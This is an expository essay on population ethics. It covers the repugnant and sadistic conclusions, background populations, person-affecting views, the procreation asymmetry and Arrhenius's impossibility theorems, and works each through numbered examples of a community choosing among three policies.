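If the range starts at zero, the rule avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, but it does so by leaving the populations concerned unranked. On a range from 0 to 30, adding 100 people at 20 is better than adding 5 at −100 if we use the bottom of the range and worse if we use the top, so the rule ranks the hundred decent lives neither above nor below the five terrible ones. Nor does it rank 100 people at 70 above 7,001 people at 1, the judgement that made people want to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius doubts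 that this is satisfactory. If we can compare different people's welfare, he sees no clear reason why someone who cares only about welfare should find a population with very high welfare incomparable with one whose welfare is very low.

### The lives a choice leaves alone

The total and critical-level rules are additive, meaning that each life contributes a fixed amount to the total, regardless of who else exists. The average and variable-value rules are non-additive, so a decision can depend on people it does not affect. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) consider the background population, which is everyone who will exist whatever we choose. They proved that as this population grows, the average and variable-value rules come to give the same rankings as a critical-level rule with c equal to the background population's average welfare.

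The effect can appear with quite small numbers. On the average view, Conserve is the best of the three policies. But if 232 other individuals with a welfare of zero exist elsewhere, the average across everyone is higher under Expand than under Conserve, even though nothing about the community has changed.

The real background population is enormous if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas assume that a hundred billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That makes about 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> past mammals, against fewer than 10<sup>10</sup> living humans. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex still leaves the equivalent of about 10<sup>13</sup> humans. The animals' average welfare is much harder to estimate. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that it is close to zero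 and quite plausibly negative, since most of these animals live briefly and many die in infancy. They also consider that huge alien civilisations may make up most of the background population, in which case its average welfare could be almost anything.

If the background average is close to zero, the average view behaves much like the total view in practice and leads to something very like the repugnant conclusion. Against a background of a million lives at zero, adding 8,000 people at 1 raises the average more than adding 100 people at 70. If the background average is below zero, adding lives that are slightly worse than nothing can count as an improvement. If it is well above zero, the average view leads to a version of the sadistic conclusion instead. Which of these problems an additive rule has depends on its critical level, whereas for the average view it depends on who else exists.

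Background populations also change what the average view implies about human extinction. Tarsney and Thomas compare a present generation of 10<sup>10</sup> people at a welfare level of 1 with a possible future of 10<sup>17</sup> people at a level of 2. They calculate how much average welfare the present generation should give up for each unit of reduction in the probability of a catastrophe that would prevent this future. The rate is about 2 with no background population, about 4,000 with 10<sup>13</sup> background lives at welfare level zero, and about 20 million with 10<sup>20</sup>, which is the same as on the corresponding critical-level rule. The size of the future may therefore dominate decisions even for people who choose the average view to avoid this.

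If we reply by ignoring the past and averaging only over the people our choices can still affect, two agents with the same rule can end up at odds. Suppose Ann must create either one person at welfare 0, who will live and die before Bob makes his choice, or one person at −1, who will live after it. Bob must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann's person has already died, Bob ignores them and creates the one person at 6, for an average of 6. If Ann's person is still to live, Bob includes them and creates the three people at 5, because that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Ann foresees this and calculates that the person at −1 followed by Bob's three gives an average of 3.5, while the person at 0 followed by Bob's one gives 3. So she creates the person at −1 to influence Bob's choice, although both of them would have thought it better to have the person at 0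 followed by the three at 5.

People who follow a rule that depends on the background population can also be manipulated, as Tarsney and Thomas point out in the 2020 preprint of the same paper, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. In their example, everyone in our galaxy holds the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy holds the total view. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with bland lives and send us proof. The average view would then lead us to act almost as if we held the total view. We could not do the same to them, because on the total view distant lives make no difference to which local option is best. Tarsney and Thomas think opportunities for such manipulation may be limited in reality, because the existing background population could be too large for anyone to shift.

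### Avoiding both conclusions

Since the repugnant and sadistic conclusions tend to come as alternatives, a rule that avoids both while still ranking every population would be a real advance. The economist Norihito Sakamoto constructed one in a paper that appeared online in January 2025 (Sakamoto (2024), *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*). It keeps four standard conditions:

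- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which level of welfare.
- Strong Pareto: raising someone's welfare without lowering anyone else's makes things better.
- Pigou-Dalton transfer: moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, never makes things worse.
- Extended continuity: tiny changes in people's welfare never cause a sudden jump in the ranking of populations of given sizes.

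The rule adds two quantities. The first grows with total welfare but has a ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (multiply the N levels together and take the Nth root), which drops to zero if anyone is at or below the neutral level. Suppose the first quantity runs from 0 to 10 for populations with positive welfare. Then 100 people at welfare level 70 score at least 70, while any number of people at level 1 score at most 11, so the rule avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also avoids the sadistic conclusion, because adding people above zero raises the first quantity, while adding people below zero lowers it and reduces the geometric mean to zero.

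The drawback is that one neutral life can drastically lower a utopia's score. If we add a single person at exactly zero to the 100 people at 70, the geometric mean becomes zero and the score falls to 10 at most. One person living alone at 11 would then rank above all 101 of them. Making the hundred happier could not offset this, because their contribution has already reached its limit. Sakamoto gives the example of a galactic utopia with trillions of happy people and calls the result unacceptable.

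The rule gives up a fifth condition, that sufficiently large gains to the others can make up for adding one person at zero. Sakamoto proved that no rule can meet this condition, avoid both conclusions and satisfy even weakened versions of the standard conditions. Dropping continuity instead makes a rule possible, but then one life slightly below zero outweighs any gain to people who are already happy. Sakamoto describes the escape as superficial.

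### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Because every way of avoiding the repugnant conclusion has such serious problems, some philosophers accept it. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer have defended it, Huemer in a 2008 article, *In Defence of Repugnance*. *Population Ethics* collects several arguments for accepting it, some of which aim to explain away our reaction against it. We are bad at grasping very large numbers, so we may not appreciate how much value billions of slightly good lives add up to. We may picture lives barely worth living as bad, when by definition they are good for the people living them; some critics think that a life of potatoes and Muzak would not be worth living at all. We may also imagine ourselves in each population and pick the one we would rather join.

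The point about large numbers seems the weakest. Sakamoto introduces the repugnant conclusion with small numbers, comparing 10 people at welfare level 10 with 101 people at level 1, and many people will still feel that the smaller group is better. The point about what a barely good life is like has more force, because our judgment of the thought experiment depends almost entirely on how we picture life at level 1. That point does less to make the very repugnant conclusion acceptable, because some of the people in it are suffering.

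There is also an argument that if every rule has some implication we dislike, the repugnant conclusion may be the one to accept. Almost everyone accepts some trade-off between the number of people and how well their lives go. For example, our world of eight billion people is surely better than a world with one person who is slightly happier than our average. The total view makes that trade-off at a constant rate, and it meets the other conditions used in the standard impossibility proofs.

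In a joint statement, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers and economists took the more modest position that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö signed, as one would expect, and so did Tarsney. Ng also signed, although his variable-value rule avoids the conclusion. The statement is not a survey of the field, and the signatories left open whether the right theory, if anyone finds it, will imply the conclusion. A designer who follows their advice would not rule out the total view just because it implies the repugnant conclusion, but would still need some other reason to have the system recommend Expand over Conserve.

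## Views on which creating a happy person adds no value

On the total view, Expand ranks first because the welfare of the 250 people born under that policy is a reason to create them. Many people think it isn't. We don't usually think a couple who decide not to have a happy child have passed up a chance to do good, though we would think so if they refused to cheer up a child who already exists. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed this up in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." In this debate, "happy" means having a life worth living, and "miserable" means having a life below the neutral level.

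Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls the idea that creating a happy person adds no value the intuition of neutrality. He shares it and points out how much ordinary policy relies on it. When safer roads save people from an early death, many of them go on to have children, and the total welfare of their descendants will usually far exceed their own. Economists leave these descendants out when they value road safety.

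### Why a happy child might make nothing better

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) answered the common objection that utilitarians must have as many children as possible so long as the children would be happy. He took utilitarians to believe that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. This doesn't require there to be more people.

Narveson imagined a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. This is because a city of extremely happy Martians is going to join the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thought that anyone who expects a happy child to increase the general happiness makes the same mistake as the king. The child is not happier than before either, because it did not exist before. The example also counts against the average view, which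 implies that the Martians' arrival makes Fervia better.

Narveson concluded that population size is "purely a matter of taste", except where it affects other people. He denied that a universe with people in it is morally better than an empty one. He has since given up utilitarianism but still holds that parents do not give life to a child, because there is nobody there to receive it.

### Existing, necessary and actual people

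Narveson's position is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Such views differ over who counts as "someone". Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, distinguishes three versions:

- Presentism: only existing people count.
- Necessitarianism: only people who will exist whatever we choose count, whether or not they are alive yet.
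- Actualism: only people who actually exist at some time count, and who they are may depend on what we choose.

Suppose a man leaves broken glass in a wood, where it will wound a child a hundred years later. Presentists think he has no reason to bury the glass, because the child isn't alive yet, while necessitarians think he does have a reason, because the child will exist whether or not he buries it.

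In the three-policy example, both views favour Deplete. Nobody born under one policy would exist under another, so only the 100 people already alive count. Both views would still favour Deplete if the 50 new people lived at −50 instead of 50, because neither gives any weight to the misery of people who exist only because of the policy chosen.

Ben Bradley has described, but not endorsed, a repair that adds up the positive welfare of necessary people and subtracts everyone's negative welfare. This gives us a reason not to create miserable people, but it still favours Deplete over Conserve in the original example, so it does not solve the non-identity problem. It also has the alarming implication that if we could create a billion happy people and one miserable person, the miserable life would count against doing so and the happy lives would not count in favour.

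Actualism initially looks better. Parfit described, but did not accept, a version on which it is wrong to do what would be bad for, or worse for, the people who ever live. If we create a miserable child, that child is one of those people, so we have done something bad for one of them. If we don't create a happy child, no such child ever lives, so we have done nothing bad for anyone.

Actualism has a problem because our choice determines who the actual people are. In Frick's example, we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. If we create J, only J's suffering counts, so actualism implies that we should have created K, and likewise that we should have created J if we create K. Yet most of us would say that we should create J.

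Happy lives raise the opposite problem. Suppose we count being created as good for a person in proportion to their welfare, and assign them zero in outcomes where they don't exist. Each row below covers the people who would exist if one policy were chosen, and shows their total welfare under each of the three policies.

| Policy chosen | Their welfare under Conserve | Under Deplete | Under Expand |
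|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 10,500 | 7,200 | 6,000 |
| Deplete | 7,000 | 9,700 | 6,000 |
| Expand | 7,000 | 7,200 | 16,000 |

Whichever policy the community chooses will turn out to have been the best one for the people who actually exist. This does not help an adviser, who has to make a recommendation before the community chooses. Frick holds that whether an act is right cannot depend on whether we perform it. He calls this principle normative invariance, and actualism violates it. An AI system that followed this version of actualism and could predict the community's choice would endorse that choice, whatever it was.

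### The procreation asymmetry

Two beliefs that many people find obvious motivate these attempts. The first is that we have a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would be miserable, and the second is that we have no moral reason to create a person merely because their life would be happy. Philosophers call this combination the procreation asymmetry.

It is hard to justify one half without undermining the other. If we have no reason to create a happy child because nobody misses out when we don't, then we also seem to have no reason to avoid creating a miserable child, because nobody is spared when we don't. If we have a reason not to create a miserable life because it is bad for the person who lives it, then we also seem to have a reason to create a happy life, because it is good for the person who lives it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has pointed out that we can call a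 life good for the person who lives it without comparing it with non-existence, because it is enough that the good things in the life outweigh the bad.

The common belief that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them doesn't explain the asymmetry. As Frick observes, our reasons not to create a miserable life seem just as strong as our reasons not to make an existing life miserable. So whether a person already exists seems to matter only for benefits, because we often have weighty reasons to help existing people but seem to have none to create happy ones.

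Narveson argued that if we have a duty to relieve the suffering of anyone who exists, we can break it only if someone suffers. The parents of a miserable child therefore break it, but a childless couple does not. A duty to make people happy would have the same form, so the couple would not break that one either. This argument assumes that all our duties about welfare are conditional on someone existing, which defenders of the total view deny. Narveson also noticed that duties of this form can have an awkward result. If we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, we would break it by having almost any child, because almost no child will be as happy as possible. He inferred that we have no such duty.

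Melinda Roberts proposes that a person suffers a loss whenever we could have given them more welfare than we did, and she allows that never being born can be a loss. But on her view a loss matters morally only if the person exists in the outcome where they suffer it, and gains matter only when they prevent losses that matter. Both halves of the asymmetry follow. Frick objects that she gives no independent reason for treating gains and losses differently. She answers that treating them alike would fail to account for the asymmetry, which is true but won't persuade anyone who doubts the asymmetry.

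### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Frick thinks our reasons to give people welfare are conditional on those people existing. He thinks presentists, necessitarians and actualists ask the wrong question when they argue about whose welfare matters, because they all accept the utilitarian assumption that if welfare matters, we have reason to bring more of it into existence.

Promises work in a similar way, as Narveson had also noticed. If I know I won't be able to walk your dog tomorrow, I have a reason not to promise to, but knowing that I will be able to doesn't give me a reason to promise. Practical needs can have the same structure. Someone without a working oxygen mask has a reason not to climb Everest, but having one is not a reason to climb it.

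Frick supports the second half of the asymmetry by arguing that people's welfare matters because people themselves matter, and that people matter because of properties they have, such as the ability to choose their own ends. Someone who never exists has no properties. So if we never create a happy child, there is nobody for whose sake we should regret the missing happiness.

To explain both halves together, he proposes that we have a reason to ensure that if we create a person, their life is at least worth living. We can comply by creating nobody or by creating someone whose life is worth living. If a child's life would unavoidably be miserable, we can comply only by not creating the child, so we have a reason not to. If the child's life would be good, we comply whether or not we create the child, so the principle does not favour having the child.

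The wording is important. If the principle were that we acquire a reason to make a person's life worth living once we create them, that reason would arise too late to count against creating them.

Frick adds a Selection Requirement to deal with the non-identity problem. If we are going to create one of two people, we have a reason to create the one whose life would go better, but this gives us no reason to create anyone. The requirement supports Conserve over Deplete, since the 50 new people would live at 70 instead of 50. As he states it, it compares only two possible people, so it does not settle whether 250 new people at 40 are preferable to 50 at 70.

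His account also makes the comparison between two outcomes depend on which other options are available. If a woman can have either a moderately happy child or no child, both choices are permissible. If she could just as easily have a very happy child, it becomes wrong to have the moderately happy one, though having no child is still permissible. An adviser who agreed with Frick could not use a single ranking of outcomes for every decision.

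### Reasons for and reasons against

The main objection is that Frick assumes the asymmetry instead of explaining it. He accepts that the misery a person would suffer can be a reason not to create them, even though they will never exist if we act rightly. According to the online essay *Against Conditional Beneficence*, we should then also accept that the happiness a person would enjoy can be a reason to create them.

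Frick's argument about regret does not rule this out. It shows at most that if we never create a happy person, there is nobody for whose sake we should regret it. We could argue in the same way that if we never create a miserable person, there is nobody for whose sake we should be glad, and conclude that misery gives us no reason against creating anyone. Frick would reject that conclusion, so he needs a further reason to accept the first argument and not the second.

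Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also conclude that Frick relies on a further asymmetry that he leaves unexplained. Frick admits that his principle is itself asymmetric, since it gives us reasons to avoid bad lives but none to seek good ones, and says he needs the argument about why people matter to avoid begging the question. If that argument fails, his account still describes the asymmetry more neatly than its rivals do and fits our judgements about Clare and about Conserve and Deplete, but it would give defenders of the total view no reason to change their minds.

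The comparison with promises raises another problem. Breaking a promise is bad, but keeping one seems merely neutral, so if people are like promises in this respect, the best we can say of a happy life is that nothing has gone wrong. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that this is disrespectful to humanity. Frick could answer that people matter a great deal and that he denies only that this is a reason to create more of them.

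The same essay raises a difficulty about the Selection Requirement. Suppose a child with a severe congenital condition has the best life possible for her, while another child has a much better life that could have been even better. If we judged each life against its own maximum, we would have to prefer creating the first child. Frick avoids this by judging all lives on one scale with no upper limit. But then it seems we should regret, for a chicken's own sake, that its happy life is less rich than a human's, which is hard to believe.

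In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer distinguishes reasons that can require us to act from reasons that can only permit us to. On his view, the suffering in a future life can require us not to create it, while the happiness in that life can permit us to create it but never require us to. This helps explain how having children can be permissible even though every child will suffer to some extent. On any strict form of the asymmetry, suffering counts against having children and happiness doesn't count at all, so it looks wrong to have any. But Pummer also expressed the opposite view in *Adding Happy People*, that no defence of the asymmetry succeeds and that we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

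### What "neutral" could mean

The discussion so far has been about what we have reason to do, but an adviser also needs to know which outcomes are better. Broome argues that the intuition of neutrality fails when applied to that question. He interprets it as the claim that a world with an extra person is neither better nor worse than the same world without her. Nobody believes this about a life full of suffering, so he supposes that it holds within a neutral range of welfare levels.

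Suppose the neutral range of welfare levels includes 40 and 60. A hundred people live at 70, and we can add Mary at 40, add her at 60, or not add her, without affecting anyone else. If adding her is exactly neutral at both levels, each outcome with Mary is exactly as good as the one without her, so the two outcomes with her are equally good. But she is better off at 60 than at 40, and nobody is worse off, so the outcome in which she has 60 is better.

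It follows that at most one welfare level can be exactly neutral. That level would be a critical level, and adding anyone above it would make things better, which the intuition denies.

A natural fallback is that adding Mary makes the outcome neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Broome compares this with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French forces. Perhaps neither option was better, but they weren't equally good either, because slightly improving one would not have made it better than the other. If adding Mary is neutral in this sense, we can consistently say that she is better off at 60 than at 40 and that neither outcome is better or worse than leaving her out. The critical-range rule works this way.

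Broome replies that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel real losses and gains. Suppose that one of the hundred is Adam, and compare three outcomes:

- Adam has 70 and Mary does not exist.
- Adam has 70 and Mary has 40.
- Adam has 60 and Mary has 60.

Adding Mary at 40 is neutral, so the second outcome is not worse than the first. The third is better than the second, since total welfare is higher and Adam and Mary are equally well off, so it can't be worse than the first either. But Adam is 10 points worse off in the third outcome than in the first, and the only other change is the addition of a person in the neutral range. Since a loss combined with a neutral change should still be a loss, the third outcome should be worse than the first.

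The effect grows with the number of people added. With a critical range from 40 to 60, adding 1,000 people at 50 counts as a gain of 10,000 if we use the bottom of the range and as a loss of 10,000 if we use the top. If we also reduced all 100 existing people from 70 to zero, a loss of 7,000, the rule would not rank the result as worse. If existing people instead gained 7,000, the rule would not rank the result as better.

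Broome's own example is climate change, which he expected to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year for centuries. It will also change how many people are ever born, because those it kills will have no more children and because vast numbers will have to migrate. These differences persist from one generation to the next, so the change in population will almost certainly be larger than the number killed. If that change is neutral in the greedy sense, it will probably cancel the badness of the deaths, and we would have to say that climate change is not bad, which he thought absurd. The same reasoning would apply to most taxes and social policies, since they also affect how many people are born.

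Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, denies that greediness is an unacceptable feature of neutrality. He argues that a world with Mary and a world without her can't be ranked if we may reasonably prefer either one. This makes greediness less mysterious, because someone who may prefer the world with Mary may also prefer it when Adam is slightly worse off in it. But Broome's practical problem remains, because an adviser who accepted greedy neutrality could say little about any policy with large effects on population, however much it helped or hurt people already alive.

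Broome therefore gave up the intuition as a claim about goodness. He called the result a hard conclusion, since we must now put a value on changes in population, which may be the most important effect of many policies, and we don't know how to do it. He left open the possibility that part of the intuition survives as a claim about responsibility. A couple might do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better, and perhaps we are similarly entitled to ignore the effects of climate change on population.

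### Counting only the children who are born

The economist John Quiggin thinks philosophers should never have started counting people who might not be born. Writing as John Q (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, he blames Henry Sidgwick, who argued in 1874 that the population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. Earlier utilitarians had favoured smaller families, and one of them, Francis Place, took legal risks to publish information about contraception. On Quiggin's reading, these earlier utilitarians counted the existing population and the children who would actually be born, but not "hypothetical additional people" who might raise the total.

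The philosopher Chris Bertram replied below the post that we cannot separate these two groups, because anyone who will be born might not have been if people or governments had chosen differently. In the three-policy example, the children who will be born could be either of two groups of 50 or a group of 250, and we can't say which until the community has chosen.

Quiggin answered with the example of a family deciding whether to have a child. The parents should give the child's welfare the same weight as everyone else's when they imagine life with the child, but there is no child to give weight to when they imagine life without one. This avoids the circularity of actualism, because we judge each option by the welfare of the people who would exist under it. He had used the same comparison in an earlier post, *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (John Q 2023), to argue for maximising average welfare,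 which would favour Conserve.

But the average view is not neutral about making happy people. If a family's average wellbeing is 70, adding a child at 80 raises the average and adding a child at 60 lowers it. The first child would count as an improvement, for the reason the king of Fervia gave, and the second as a loss, although the second child's life is good and nobody else is affected. Quiggin gives no weight to a child who is never born, but whether the child is born still changes the average. His proposal also has the other problems of the average view.

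Bertram also complained that Quiggin was restricting the scope of utilitarianism just to avoid conclusions he disliked. Quiggin replied that the search for an ethical theory with precise axioms and unlimited scope was doomed anyway. Similar ambitions in voting theory and mathematics had ended in impossibility theorems, he said, and social welfare theorists often treat the repugnant conclusion as a result of that kind. But an impossibility theorem proves only that we can't keep every condition we would like, which doesn't settle whether to give up the condition that a theory should cover people who might never be born.

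## Why no ranking of populations meets every plausible condition

An impossibility theorem in population ethics proves that no ranking of populations can meet all of a few conditions that each seem to be requirements for a good ranking. At least one of the conditions must be false, unless the mistake is in the background assumptions about what a ranking is.

Testing rules one at a time leaves open the possibility that the next one will work. In 1991, for example, Sider thought that an acceptable compromise between total and average welfare was perhaps "just around the bend". A theorem can rule out this possibility because it also covers rules that nobody has thought of yet. Arrhenius has proved several such theorems.

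### Four conditions and three steps

The theorem that Eckersley picks out as Arrhenius's simplest has four conditions:

- Quality: some population of equally well-off people with excellent lives is at least as good as every population whose lives are barely worth living, however large.
- Inequality Aversion: take any three welfare levels and any number of people at the highest. If enough other people are at the lowest, moving everyone to the middle level is at least as good as leaving them unequal.
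- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with higher welfare is better.
- Dominance Addition: making all the original people better off, and also adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make a population worse.

Quality amounts to denying the repugnant conclusion. Suppose that 100 people at welfare level 80 are a population of the kind Quality describes. The proof, which follows Thomas's short version in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, then takes three steps.

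| Population | Compared with the row above | Condition used |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at 80 | | |
| 100 at 81 and 10,000 at 1 | No worse | Dominance Addition |
| 10,100 at 2 | At least as good | Inequality Aversion |
| 10,100 at 3 | Better | Egalitarian Dominance |

If "no worse" means "at least as good", it follows that 10,100 people at 3 are better than 100 people at 80, which contradicts Quality. Some philosophers read "no worse" more weakly, so that it also covers populations we can't rank against each other. Thomas points out that even on this reading, 100 people at 80 are not at least as good as 10,100 people at 3, which is enough to contradict Quality. The same argument works if the population that satisfies Quality is instead a billion people at 95.

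The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration, since Inequality Aversion guarantees that some number of added people is large enough but doesn't specify the number. When everyone moves to 2, each of the 100 loses 79 points and each added person gains 1, so if all points count equally, 7,900 added people are enough. Someone who thinks it takes 1,000 points of gain to make up for each point lost would need 7.9 million. To reject the condition, you have to think that for some levels no number would be enough.

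The argument resembles the mere addition paradox, but its first step is harder to reject. In the paradox, the original people gain nothing when others join them. To reject the first step here, a critic has to say that the change makes things worse even though it benefits every original person and the added people have lives worth living.

### Arrhenius's theorem of 2000

Some people will say exactly that, and reject Dominance Addition. The theorem Arrhenius published in 2000 does not use it. Its three conditions are:

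- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the original ones, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- Minimal Non-Extreme Priority: there is some number n such that adding n people with very high welfare and one person slightly below zero is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

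Arrhenius proved that any ranking that meets these conditions implies the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or what he calls the anti-egalitarian conclusion. The anti-egalitarian conclusion is that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size whose average welfare is higher.

To follow the proof with numbers, suppose that 10 is a large enough n and that we want to avoid all three conclusions. Each population below is then at least as good as the one above it.

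| Population | Why it is at least as good as the row above |
|---|---|
| 100 at 80 and 10,010 at 3 | |
| 100 at 80 and 11 at 4 | Addition, in the way explained below |
| 110 at 80 and 1 at −1 | Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |
| 110 at 80 and 10,000 at 1 | To avoid the sadistic conclusion |
| 10,110 at 2 | To avoid the anti-egalitarian conclusion, since the average rises from 1.9 to 2 |

But the population in the top row also has 10,110 members, all above 2. By Dominance, it is better than the population in the bottom row, so the ranking is circular.

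Addition helps show that adding the 11 people at 4 is no worse than adding the 10,010 people at 3. A population of 10,110 people all at 4 is the same size as the top row and has a higher average, so it is at least as good. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, 100 people at 80 must be at least as good as those 10,110 people at 4. So adding the 10,010 people at 3 to the 100 is not an improvement. If adding the 11 were worse than adding the 10,010, then adding the 11 would be bad. By Addition, adding the 10,010 would then be at least as bad, which contradicts the assumption that adding the 11 is worse.

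Every rule must therefore violate at least one condition. The total view implies the repugnant conclusion; the average, critical-level and variable-value rules imply the sadistic conclusion; and Sider's rule implies the anti-egalitarian conclusion. Arrhenius also considers a maximin rule, which prefers the population whose worst-off member is better off. It avoids all three conclusions but violates Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, since one person with welfare −1 outweighs any number of people with welfare 80. Sakamoto's rule violates the same condition for a similar reason.

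People who reject Dominance Addition still have a possible reply to the theorem. They already believe that adding people with good lives can make things worse. They could accept the sadistic conclusion in this case and say that adding ten thousand such people might make things worse than adding one person at −1 would.

### Giving up transitivity

Both proofs assume that "at least as good as" is transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Temkin and Rachels question whether "better than" is transitive. Without transitivity, we could accept every step in the tables and still rank 100 people at 80 above 10,100 people at 3.

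Arrhenius (2022) replies in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* that we can prove similar theorems without transitivity. He instead uses Maximality, the condition that in any set of populations at least one is not worse than any other. If Maximality fails, whichever population we pick, we could have picked a better one.

He also gives a version about right and wrong action, to answer people who think that the paradoxes affect only claims about which outcomes are better. Boonin had suggested that the paradox about goodness has no satisfying solution but that the one about what we ought to do can be solved. Suppose we must choose one of the four populations in the simpler proof. Arrhenius's argument then runs as follows:

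1. It is wrong to choose 10,100 people at 2, because we could have the same number at 3.
2. If that is wrong, it is also wrong to choose 100 people at 81 and 10,000 at 1, which is less equal and has a lower average.
3. If that is wrong, it is also wrong to choose 100 people at 80, since we could have made all of them better off and added people with lives worth living.
4. If that is wrong, it is also wrong to choose 10,100 people at 3, because their lives are barely worth living.

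Every option is therefore wrong. Arrhenius finds this implausible, because it should at least be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly. We could instead hold that no moral judgments apply to such cases, but then we couldn't call any option wrong, even if we added a fifth in which everyone has a terrible life. Choosing that fifth option would clearly be wrong.

The third step is open to doubt. Frick holds that what we may do depends on our other options. On a view like his, it may be wrong to create 10,000 people at 1 when we could create 10,000 at 3, but that does not make it wrong to create no one. Arrhenius acknowledges that this condition may not be sensitive enough to context. He thinks we can replace it with conditions that are much harder to deny, such as one against adding a certain number of horrible lives when we could add good lives instead.

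### Leaving some populations unranked

A ranking is complete if, for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 requires completeness. The simpler theorem doesn't, but three of its conditions require one population to be better than another or at least as good. An incomplete ranking can fail such a condition just by leaving the two populations unranked.

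For example, a critical range from 0 to 40 leaves 100 people at 80 unranked against 100 at 81 with 10,000 at 1, and also against 10,100 at 3. It makes the comparisons that Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance require. It also meets Dominance Addition, if an unranked population counts as "no worse". It violates only Quality, without implying the repugnant conclusion.

Eckersley proved that a ranking that avoids this kind of circle by leaving comparisons open must leave at least two of them open. If we left open only the comparison between 100 people at 80 and 10,100 at 3, the other comparisons would settle it by transitivity.

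​This exit has a modest logical price but a large practical one, since it brings back the greedy neutrality that Broome objected to.

 

Arrhenius doubts critical ranges because people who care only about welfare have no clear reason to leave gaps in the ranking. His doubt assumes that we can compare different people's welfare. If we can't, he thinks far too much would go unranked. We would also face Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, according to which no satisfactory method combines individual rankings into a single social one. Another possible reason for gaps is that we can't weigh welfare against other values that matter, such as liberty. But the problem returns if we stipulate that the populations in the proof do not differ in liberty.

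A related proposal is that some comparisons are vague, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that one population is better. *Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016) calls this a promising way to escape the theorems or at least soften them. However, gaps in the ranking do not help with every theorem. Sakamoto notes that his impossibility proof does not need completeness.

### Welfare that does not come in small steps

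Arrhenius concedes that Inequality Aversion is not especially compelling by itself. He derives it from the condition Non-Elitism, under which we can make up for a slight loss to one person by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level. In the simpler proof, we could lower each of the 100 people from 81 to 2 in slight steps and make up for each step by raising others. Thomas suggests thinking of a step as the welfare someone gets from eating a gram of chocolate.

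This derivation assumes Finite Fine-Grainedness, the claim that a finite number of slight steps connects any two welfare levels. A thought experiment by Roger Crisp casts doubt on this claim. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster that feels mild, constant pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better by the same amount, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

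Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, describes Lexical Totalism, a theory that fits this judgement. It represents welfare by two numbers, one for higher goods such as love, autonomy and meaning, and one for lower goods such as simple pleasure. We add up each number across each population and rank populations by their totals for higher goods, using the totals for lower goods only to break ties.

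Suppose Haydn's life is (10, 0) and a hundred-year oyster life is (0, 100). A hundred lives like Haydn's have a total of (1,000, 0), which ranks above any number of oyster lives, so the theory satisfies Quality. It violates Inequality Aversion, because no number of oysters gaining a hundredth year can make up for reducing one life like Haydn's to an oyster life. But the violation does not seem so bad in this case.

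It is hard to say whether welfare has this structure. Love, autonomy and meaning seem to come in degrees, and a life with slightly less of one of them seems only slightly worse. Defenders of lexical theories reply that what matters most may be whether a life is meaningful at all, or that a very good life may need several goods together, so that losing any one makes it much worse. Thornley finds these replies plausible enough to keep the question open.

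Thornley then argues that we don't need to answer this question. Nobody making a real decision about population knows exactly who will exist as a result, so we need a ranking of prospects, which assign probabilities to different populations. He replaces Non-Elitism with a weaker condition about risk. It requires only that there is some small increase in one person's risk of falling to a lower level that we can make up for by raising enough worse-off people to that level.

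The increase can be as small as 10<sup>−100</sup>. If you had flipped a coin with that probability of landing heads a billion times a second since the Big Bang, your chance of having seen even one head would be below 10<sup>−73</sup>. It is hard to believe that no benefit to any number of others could outweigh so small a risk.

Yet small risks add up. Suppose, for simplicity, that a million oysters gaining a year each would make up for a one-in-a-thousand increase in the risk that Haydn becomes an oyster. After a thousand such increases, Haydn is certain to become an oyster and a billion oysters have gained a year. Each change leaves things at least as good as before, so by transitivity the whole series does too. Lexical Totalism rules out this trade. Thornley uses the same method to restore all six of Arrhenius's theorems without assuming Finite Fine-Grainedness.

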